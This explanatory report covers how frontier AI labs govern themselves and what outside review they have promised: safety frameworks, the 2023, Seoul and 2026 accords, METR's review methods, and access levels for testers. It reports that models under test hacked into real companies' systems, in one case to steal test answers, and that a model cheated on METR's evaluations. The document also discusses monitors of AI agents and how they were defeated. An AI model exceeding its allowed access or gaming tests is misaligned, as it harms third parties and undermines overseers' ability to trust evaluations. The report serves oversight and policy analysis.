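# Self-governance by AI labs: promises of independent review and who decides on safeguards

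## What does it mean for AI labs to govern themselves?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write, program, do research and, increasingly, work through long tasks on a computer without supervision. Building one takes so much computing power that only a handful of companies do it. These companies are known as frontier labs, or just labs. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX).

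A safeguard is any measure a lab takes to prevent harm from its models. A lab can train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, monitor what the model does, restrict who may use it, or guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could copy and run). Delaying or cancelling a release is also a safeguard.

Labs govern themselves by settling these matters on their own, mostly under rules they wrote. No US agency has to approve a frontier model before it goes on sale. The White House runs a voluntary scheme in which companies can submit a model for government review up to 30 days before release, but Scripps News reported in September 2026 that the government had not published which models qualify or how the review works. The labs could in theory slow down at any time, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out,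 but in practice they compete with one another, the White House wants to keep the American lead over China, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are looking to list on the stock market.

### From training to release

By the time the public can use a model, the lab has made a string of decisions about it:

- Whether to train it, and how tightly to contain it during training. Under the process that the company describes in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training runs have no live internet access.
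- Whether employees may use it. OpenAI treats use by its own staff as a separate stage between research and public release, and requires a safety review before a model enters it. This stage is easy to overlook. One of the models in the most serious incident of 2026 was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have reached it.
- Which dangers to test for. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company chose to track biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and moved persuasion out of the framework. Google DeepMind does test for harmful manipulation. Meta's list has only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks on it.
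- What result counts as too dangerous. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft has a "Critical" level for models that significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled person, so the same test result could be High at one company and, depending on who counts as low-skilled, Critical at the other.
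- Which safeguards to add, and how much they must achieve. OpenAI's requirement is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient.
- Whether to release the model, and to whom. In 2026 OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.
- What to publish: which test results, how much of the reasoning, and whether to tell anyone when something goes wrong.

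Labs write down their answers to some of these questions in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the lab tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Most frameworks are built around an if-then rule. If a model reaches a certain level of ability (a "capability threshold"), the lab must have certain protections in place before it goes further. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI, for instance, had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development.

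A lab can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic's has reached version 3.4, and five of its versions date from February 2026 or later, according to the list in METR's *Published company policies*. Frequent revision can be in good faith, since a threshold that made sense for the models of 2023 may be useless for those of 2026. But it also means that a lab can change the standard while it is still building the model that has to meet it.

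Regulation has begun to constrain this arrangement. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. They must describe the thresholds they use, but they can choose those thresholds themselves. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further into the content: companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, alongside its main framework, to show how its practices line up with the law and the code.

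### Setting, checking, deciding

People debating outside review tend to conflate three jobs: setting the standard, checking whether a model or a company meets it, and deciding what happens if it doesn't. For cars, a different body does each job. A legislature sets the minimum depth of tyre tread, a garage measures it, and a licensing authority takes the car off the road if the tread is too shallow.

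An AI lab can set its own safety rules, test its models against them, decide how to respond to the results, and change the rules. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests indicated that Astra, a model in development, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI paused work on the model and, in the same month, said it wanted to revise the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. This is an example of self-governance by a lab that takes it seriously.

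A hypothetical release shows what does and doesn't change when a lab brings in an outsider. Suppose that under a lab's framework, a model is too dangerous to release if it raises novices' success at a set of laboratory tasks by more than 20 percentage points over what novices achieve with a search engine. The lab hires an outside firm to run the trial. The firm recruits two groups of novices, does the work honestly and reports a rise of 26 points.

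The lab has now handed over the checking, but it still decides what to do next, and whatever it decides, it can truthfully announce that it submitted to independent testing. It can hold the model back. It can add a filter that blocks questions about biology, declare the risk sufficiently reduced and release the model a week later, without asking the firm to repeat the trial. It can decide that 20 points was too cautious, because a competitor's model already offers the same help, and issue a new version of the framework with the threshold at 30. Or it can release the model as it is and publish a summary that mentions the trial but omits the number.

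Suppose instead that a regulator sets the 20-point limit and can block the release, while the lab runs the trial itself. Outsiders then have considerably more control, even though no independent tester has examined the model. The weak point also changes, because the decision now depends on a number that the lab produced and would have liked to be lower. A reader can therefore learn fairly little about who is in charge from the term "independent review" alone. The reader also needs to know who wrote the rule and who can act on the result.

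Company documents often state clearly who decides on safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 adds an external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The company still decides what those controls should be.

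### Three things to review

Checking itself covers several kinds of work, because a reviewer can examine a model, an organisation or an argument.

An evaluation tests a model to find out what it can do or tends to do. A typical evaluation sets the model a hacking challenge many times and records how far it gets. An audit checks whether an organisation's controls exist and work as the organisation says. Early in 2026, a METR staff member did this kind of work at Anthropic, spending three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems the lab uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer can also assess a risk report, which is a lab's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. The reviewer judges whether the conclusion follows and whether the evidence is strong enough to support it. In March 2026, METR published such a review of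 Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

Good results on one of these do not imply good results on the others. The imagined lab above could pass an audit with its 26-point model if it ran the trial it had promised, recorded the result and followed its own procedure for amending the framework. A model could also do well in every evaluation while its weights were stored on a badly protected server. Some real engagements combine the types. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes an agreement under which the evaluation firm Apollo Research will study both whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect this.

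### The incidents of summer 2026

The question of who checks the labs became urgent in the summer of 2026, when one company after another disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. The company had detected and contained the intrusion and gone to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models responsible were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. OpenAI had been testing them internally, and they had accessed Hugging Face's database to get the answers to the test. OpenAI said its security team had also noticed the activity, but that Hugging Face was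 already containing it when the two companies made contact.

Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the lab went through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while assembling records to share with METR.

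Anthropic's case went wrong at every level a reviewer might examine. Its controls failed because the test environment had an open internet connection that neither the lab nor the contractor who built it knew about. Its tests before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. In July Anthropic explained the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real and had acted recklessly. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction without waiting for METR's findings, but for some six weeks the public had only the lab's milder account.

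Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In the last case to become public, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May during an evaluation by a security firm, and Google learned of it at the end of July. Google felt that the matter did not require public disclosure, as The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported on 19 September. Google held this view even though three of its competitors had by then disclosed similar events.

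Tests run by outside organisations can also be unsafe. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, set agents a hacking challenge 122 times in July. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple. The institute's own security staff raised the alarm on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour, and its investigation found no resulting harm. The institute acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider giving the agents internet access as models became more capable. An outside partner also built the faulty environment in Anthropic's incidents.

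OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, have given different accounts of how many such incidents there were. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it had found nothing else on the scale of Hugging Face, only a small number of cases in which its models had used exposed passwords or keys to get into accounts on other services. Bonta sued the company in November and described Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. Both statements could be true, since OpenAI was ranking incidents by severity while Bonta was giving a total. But OpenAI holds most of the records that would settle the question. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all turned to the same organisation, METR, for an outside view of their incidents.

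## What have the labs promised about outside review?

The big AI labs have made three joint promises that involve outside review: at the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and in the Accord of September 2026. They have also written clauses about outsiders into their own safety frameworks. A company could cite any of these as a commitment to independent scrutiny, but they differ a lot in their wording and in what the company would have to do.

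Seven questions help in comparing the labs' promises: who does the review, what they review, when they do it, what access they get, who may publish the findings, what happens after a bad result, and by what date the company has to act. Access and publication are easy to forget. A tester who can only type questions into the finished product learns much less than one who can try the model with its safeguards switched off or read internal records of how it behaved in training. If the lab writes the only public account of a review, it can leave out the worst findings.

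The answers for the three joint promises are as follows.

| Question | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | The Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Independent experts, alongside the company's own testers | Outside testers; independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate" | An independent auditor or evaluator that the company engages |
| What do they review? | Models | Models; the company must also explain any outside role in checking its framework | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
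| When? | Around major public releases ("before their release" in the official summary) | No fixed point for outsiders; the company assesses risk before deployment | No fixed point; the controls cover both training and deployment |
| With what access? | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who may publish? | The company reports on its testing and may hold back dangerous details | The company reports, with exceptions; governments may get more | No publication promised; reviewers report to a board committee |
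| What follows a bad result? | Not specified | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep the risk below its own threshold | The company fixes the problem and a board committee sees that it does |
| By what date? | Immediately | Safety frameworks due by the French summit of early 2025 | None at first; since December, an auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

None of the three gives a reviewer a right to particular access or a right to publish, so the lab and the reviewer have to agree on both.

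### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the first promise: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of them already attacked their own models to find weaknesses, but they had never all agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release, according to Diamond's CNN report, *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. The White House and the companies worked on the text from May to July, and officials consulted safety and ethics experts from outside the industry.

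The central commitment is to "internal and external red-teaming", which means attacking a system to find out how it could fail or be misused. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists what testers should look for, including whether a model can help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, find and exploit security holes, control physical systems, or copy itself.

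The commitment is much less specific about who does the testing. The companies promised to build a testing regime "including drawing on independent domain experts", but the commitment includes little else about outsiders. A lab could meet it by paying three biologists to question the model for a week, or by giving an independent institute the model for two months.

ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from the American standards institute, reproduces a summary of the promises that commits the labs to outside testing of systems "before their release." The detailed list attaches the testing to "all major public releases" of models within scope, but does not require outside testers to finish before a release goes ahead. Both versions apply only to public releases, so neither covers a model that a lab keeps for internal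 use, like the prototype in the Hugging Face break-in.

The July promise applies only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the promise now covers practically every model the labs sell. If it means the frontier on the day of each release, the promise covers only a model more powerful than all its competitors, so a lab releasing the second most powerful model would not be committed to outside testing.

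Eight more companies joined in September 2023, signing a text with a different scope. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers only models more powerful than the most advanced one the same company has produced. This rule is better for a company that is catching up, since its new flagship counts even if a rival's is stronger. But if the threshold rises with each new flagship, the rule still leaves out the smaller and cheaper models sold alongside it. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), independent experts would carry out the testing only "in part".

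The 2023 text has the most generous publication terms of the three. Companies promised a report for every significant new public release within scope, and the report should include their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. They may withhold findings about dangerous capabilities where disclosure would be irresponsible. This exception is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helped to make a nerve agent would itself be a hazard. But the company writes the report, and the outside experts have no right to issue their own. The companies also agreed to set up bounties or prizes for people who find and report flaws, so in principle anyone could act as a kind of reviewer.

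The preamble says companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before the public gets them. But the commitments that follow set no threshold, and they don't require a company to delay release or to test again after a fix, even if experts get good instructions for a nerve agent from its model. White House officials acknowledged at the time that they had no way to enforce the promises. Diamond reported that the deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, called them a "bridge to regulation" and hoped outside testing would help prepare for government oversight.

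The companies said they intended to keep the 2023 commitments in force until there were regulations covering substantially the same issues. The United States still has no such regulations at the federal level. At the end of September 2026, President Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitments have therefore arguably never lapsed, though a company could answer that newer state and European rules now cover the same issues.

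### Seoul

Ten months later, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists most of the companies that had gone to the White House, as well as xAI, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

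In Seoul, companies turned the if-then rule into a joint promise. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, defining the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Each company must also give examples and explain how it chose the thresholds, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. Each promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring a risk back below the threshold.

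No other joint promise lets a bad result stop a model. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most prominent researchers, singled out this provision for praise but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. The company chooses the threshold and assesses whether the remaining risk is below it, so an outside finding stops a model only if the company accepts the finding.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) leaves the role of outsiders rather uncertain. The companies affirmed external red-teaming as current best practice. Their risk assessments should also consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", and they should define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". The phrase appears four times in the copy held by AGORA, a database of AI governance documents.

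The last of the eight commitments requires a company to explain "how, if at all," external actors take part in assessing the risks of its models, the adequacy of its safety framework, and whether it follows that framework. A company could meet this commitment by stating in one sentence that no outsiders take part in any of these assessments.

Even so, the clause is better thought out than it first looks, because it treats as a separate question whether the framework itself is any good, with its thresholds in the right place and its safeguards strong enough. Asking an outsider to judge that is different from testing a model or auditing a company's compliance, which are both fairly familiar by now. The other joint promises, the 2023 text and the Accord, don't provide for this kind of review.

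The companies promised public transparency about all this, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should share information they cannot publish with trusted actors such as their home governments. The companies alone weigh the benefit to society against their own commercial secrets.

### The labs' own frameworks

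After Seoul, much of the detail was left to the companies' frameworks, which they can amend. The clauses below are therefore from particular versions of those frameworks.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company can release a model without outside testing if it concludes that none is warranted. If it decides that a release warrants deeper testing of dangerous capabilities, it will work with third parties to evaluate the model when such testing is available and feasible. A similar condition applies to outside attempts to defeat OpenAI's safeguards. The internal group that recommends safeguards may also seek an independent expert's opinion, which it then considers along with the other evidence.

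Anthropic has changed the kind of outside review it promises. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024 committed the company to commission a third-party review about once a year. The reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures but would not judge the outcomes, which makes this an audit in the sense used earlier. Version 3.0, of February 2026, shifted the emphasis to risk reports. Anthropic committed to publish them regularly and, in certain circumstances, to have outside experts read them with few or no redactions and review them publicly. This is more demanding, because the reviewer can say that the lab's reasoning is wrong. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and has separately set terms for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the lab.

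Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 says the company aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities if it concludes that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The government would then learn of a danger after Google had found it, which is useful in an emergency but doesn't check whether Google looked hard enough. Labs also have agreements with government testers such as CAISI, the US office that evaluates frontier models, but those are separate from the frameworks.

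### The Accord's four layers

The Accord took much less time to produce than the 2023 commitments. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner, and sent round a draft before a White House lunch the following week. Drawing on reports by Semafor and Politico, Stan (2026) adds in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials helped shape the text. President Trump and six company executives signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026.

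Under it, each company should put in place what the signatories call four layers of controls and audits, which the Free Press Journal quoted at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned (whether they behave as their developers intend), during both training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
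2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are working, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the people running the controls, receives reports from the internal and external reviewers, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

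Finance departments at listed companies use a similar structure. Managers run the controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm checks them again, and an audit committee of the board hears from everyone. This is a sensible way to find out whether a company does what it thinks it is doing.

It was not designed to settle whether a product should exist, and the third layer, as worded, has the same limit. Suppose a lab runs a monitor that reads one in every hundred of its AI agents' sessions and raises an alarm when an agent tries to get around a restriction. The auditor confirms the sampling rate, plants some bad sessions, sees the alarm go off, and concludes that the control is operating as intended. The lab still decides whether one session in a hundred is enough and whether the model behind those agents is safe enough to release.

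A check like this would still have been useful in 2026, when Anthropic did not know that its hacking tests had an open connection to the internet. An auditor who tried to reach an outside address from inside the test environment could have found the connection before the models did.

The clause can also be read more strictly. For most dangers, the Accord requires companies only to monitor, and they can decide what good monitoring looks like. For hacking, it specifies the result: the controls are there to *ensure* that models do not break into computer systems. If the company intends its controls to achieve this, then every time a model gets into someone else's server, an auditor could fairly report that the controls are not operating as intended. The text doesn't settle which reading is right, and a lab negotiating a contract with its auditor has an obvious reason to prefer the narrower one.

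Companies can also choose what kind of "auditor or evaluator" to use. One could hire a firm to inspect records and interview staff, another could hire researchers to attack its model's safeguards, and both would comply. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Six companies could therefore produce six favourable reviews that nobody can compare. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which may in time narrow the differences.

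The Accord is stronger than the earlier promises in one respect, because its controls apply during training and so also cover models that a lab never releases. But it has no equivalent of the reports that companies promised in 2023, or of the Seoul promise to abandon a model whose risks they cannot reduce. The signatories expect the four layers to give the public confidence in the technology, but the external auditor's report goes to a board committee, and no clause requires the company to show it to anyone else.

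Zuckerberg defended the text as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", which is a fair reason for keeping it short. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. A common minimum can still be useful if it makes the weakest company improve. The signatories also allowed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump calls the Accord "morally binding", but it currently carries no legal penalty.

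### Who signed, and who did not

AP listed six signatories, four of them chief executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, signed for the other two companies. Unlike the others, Nvidia is known mainly for the chips on which the other companies train their models.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Executives from the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had accepted the principle of outside testing in both earlier promises, and each has its own safety framework.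 But they have made no promise under the Accord to hire an auditor, and the later deadlines do not apply to them.

No company based outside the United States has signed the Accord either. Mistral and Zhipu both made the Seoul commitments but have not joined. A company that wants to use a frontier model that no Accord auditor reviews therefore has many options.

### The December deadlines

The Accord set no dates. The six companies agreed to some dates on 3 December 2026, when they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments from the White House statement.

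By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee, which would review the company's compliance with the Accord.

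The last item uses a softer verb because the statement does. In the wording that CNA (2026) quoted, the companies "committed" to the internal standards but said only that each "will aim to" have its board committee meet. A company whose directors first look at the matter in March would therefore not have broken a promise, though it would have missed its aim.

The auditor starts a month before the company has to have minimum standards, so there may be little to audit against at first. This could turn out well if companies let their auditors comment on draft standards. But the commitments don't require this, and an auditor who helped write a standard would later be checking some of its own work.

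The statement also describes the auditor's job more broadly than the Accord does. As CNA quoted it, the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". That sounds like monitoring the models themselves, in which case an auditor could report that a model is dangerous even if every control on it works. But the sentence may only be a loose summary of the second and third layers. The auditors' contracts will show which meaning the companies intended, but outsiders may not see them.

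Hiring an auditor by the end of the year is the only step of the outside review with a deadline. Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the pledges remain voluntary. A company that signed a contract on 31 December would meet the commitment even if the first assessment took two years. The companies also did not agree to name the auditor, since the roadmap is the only item they agreed to announce. CNA's account of the statement names no auditor for any of the six companies, though in early December the hiring deadline was still more than three weeks away.

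## What does an outside reviewer do, and what can a review show?

The Accord requires an auditor but does not specify what the auditor will do. The fullest public record of such work comes from METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI turned to after the summer's incidents. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on frontier models since March 2023, twelve of them produced in partnership with a developer. METR takes no payment for the work, though labs give it access and free use of their models. It has moved from testing models to checking labs' arguments and, in 2026, to examining what happens inside the companies.

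### The course of a review

A review starts with an agreement about its scope. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) examined whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not assess whether the model was aligned, and it did not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. Someone who heard only that METR had tested Opus 5.5 could easily assume that it had checked both alignment and compliance.

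The lab then provides access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to running the model in OpenAI's coding software.

Testing can't reveal some facts, such as whether the lab's training taught the model to hide its intentions, so the reviewer also questions the company. OpenAI answered a written questionnaire about Sol. METR used an "assurance checklist" when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the test results were not misleading. However, a reviewer often cannot check the answers.

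METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to test a model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks to find the software tools with which the model performs best. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. These runs could finish in a day, but the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

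Finally, the reviewer writes a draft, the lab comments on it, and the review is published. METR drafted the summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card (the document in which a lab describes a new model and its tests). A reviewer can also comment on a lab's own report. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed the version of 11 February and a revised version it received on 3 March, and published both reviews with an account of the differences.

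### What each level of access allows

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three things a lab can give or withhold: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. If the tester can only query the finished product, the model will probably refuse, which reveals little about what it is capable of. The lab can help by providing a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse, and by switching off the filters that screen questions and answers. If the lab also shares the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, the tester can look for signs of whether a wrong answer was deliberate or came from a lack of ability.

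Charnock and colleagues class all of this as black-box access, because the tester still sees only the text that goes in and comes out. A lab that announces "black-box access" may therefore have given testers much more access than the public has, or hardly any more.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. A tester who can read these probabilities can estimate the risk of rare behaviour with far fewer attempts. Without them, if a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Grey-box testers may also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), which can bring out abilities that don't show up in response to ordinary questions.

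With white-box access, testers can examine the whole model, including its internal activity as it works. They can alter that activity and observe the effects, and they have a better chance of finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

Reviewers can learn other things from internal documents. A lab may only attest that its own tests did not contradict the outsiders' findings, as OpenAI once did for METR, or it may hand over full test reports and transcripts. In the virus example, the tester would know where to look if the lab shared an estimate of how much hazardous biology got past the filters on the training data. Charnock and colleagues do not include interviews in their table of kinds of access, because they are writing about testing models. Interviews become important when reviewers are examining the company, because an interviewer can ask why a figure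 changed or why nobody acted on an alarm.

Labs have legitimate reasons to limit reviewers' access. A tester who learns how to get past a filter could leak the method, and an evaluator who works for several labs could unintentionally pass ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think labs can likely manage these risks, for instance by giving reviewers access through an interface while keeping the model's weights on the lab's servers.

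Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into three access levels. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update to an existing model. The highest, white-box access with comprehensive information, might suit a big jump in ability, or a case in which the decision to release depends on the results. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was black-box on this scale, though a generous form of it. If Charnock and colleagues are right, a lab should offer more than that when it plans to base a release on the outside reviewers' findings.

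Time is often the scarcest of the three. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten, and called its evaluation preliminary. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, testers can usually find obvious problems but can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. A longer review delays the release, and the model may change so much during it that the lab never sells the version the testers examined.

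### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can manage. METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

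Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model may need only a few minutes.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but this is an average, and its results varied a lot between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

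With GPT-5.6 Sol the measure more or less broke down, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out how METR would score the final one. METR (2026) had to decide how to count these runs, and the choice made an enormous difference:

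| How METR treats a run with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, so the outside conclusion about the threshold depended partly on the lab's own numbers.

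The cheating turned out to be the more important finding. Less than three weeks after METR published its summary, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems, in which Sol had again tried to get the answers to a test. METR had seen the model cheat but could not have predicted that cheating would lead it into another company's database.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour ceiling

Even when models don't cheat, they are becoming too capable to measure well with the existing tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its public chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

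The warning reflects the limits of the test set, which had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to METR's (2026) note on its statistical assumptions. If a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, it has too few failures to show clearly where its ability runs out, and the position of the curve depends heavily on a handful of tasks and on the formula used to fit it. For the models current in March, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. A cut of that size would reduce Mythos's horizon from 16 hours to about ten.

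For a model this capable, the test can give a reason to add protections but little reason to leave them off. Suppose a lab's framework required stronger security for any model with a horizon above eight hours. The estimate would be enough to trigger the rule, since the whole interval is above eight. Now suppose the framework allowed release only if the horizon was below 40 hours. The estimate couldn't show that the model met this condition, because the interval runs to 55 hours, far beyond the longest task in the set.

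The figure is also a poor guide to reliability. If b in the formula were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody can measure the 99% level with the present tasks. One of the main designers of the method, writing for METR (2026), estimated that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Even a precise time horizon could not show whether Mythos would help a novice make a weapon, whether its filters work, or how it would use its abilities.

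Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. To time a 40-hour task, METR would have to hire a professional for a week, and preferably several. In January, most of the longer tasks in the set had no human timings. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

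### From the test to real use

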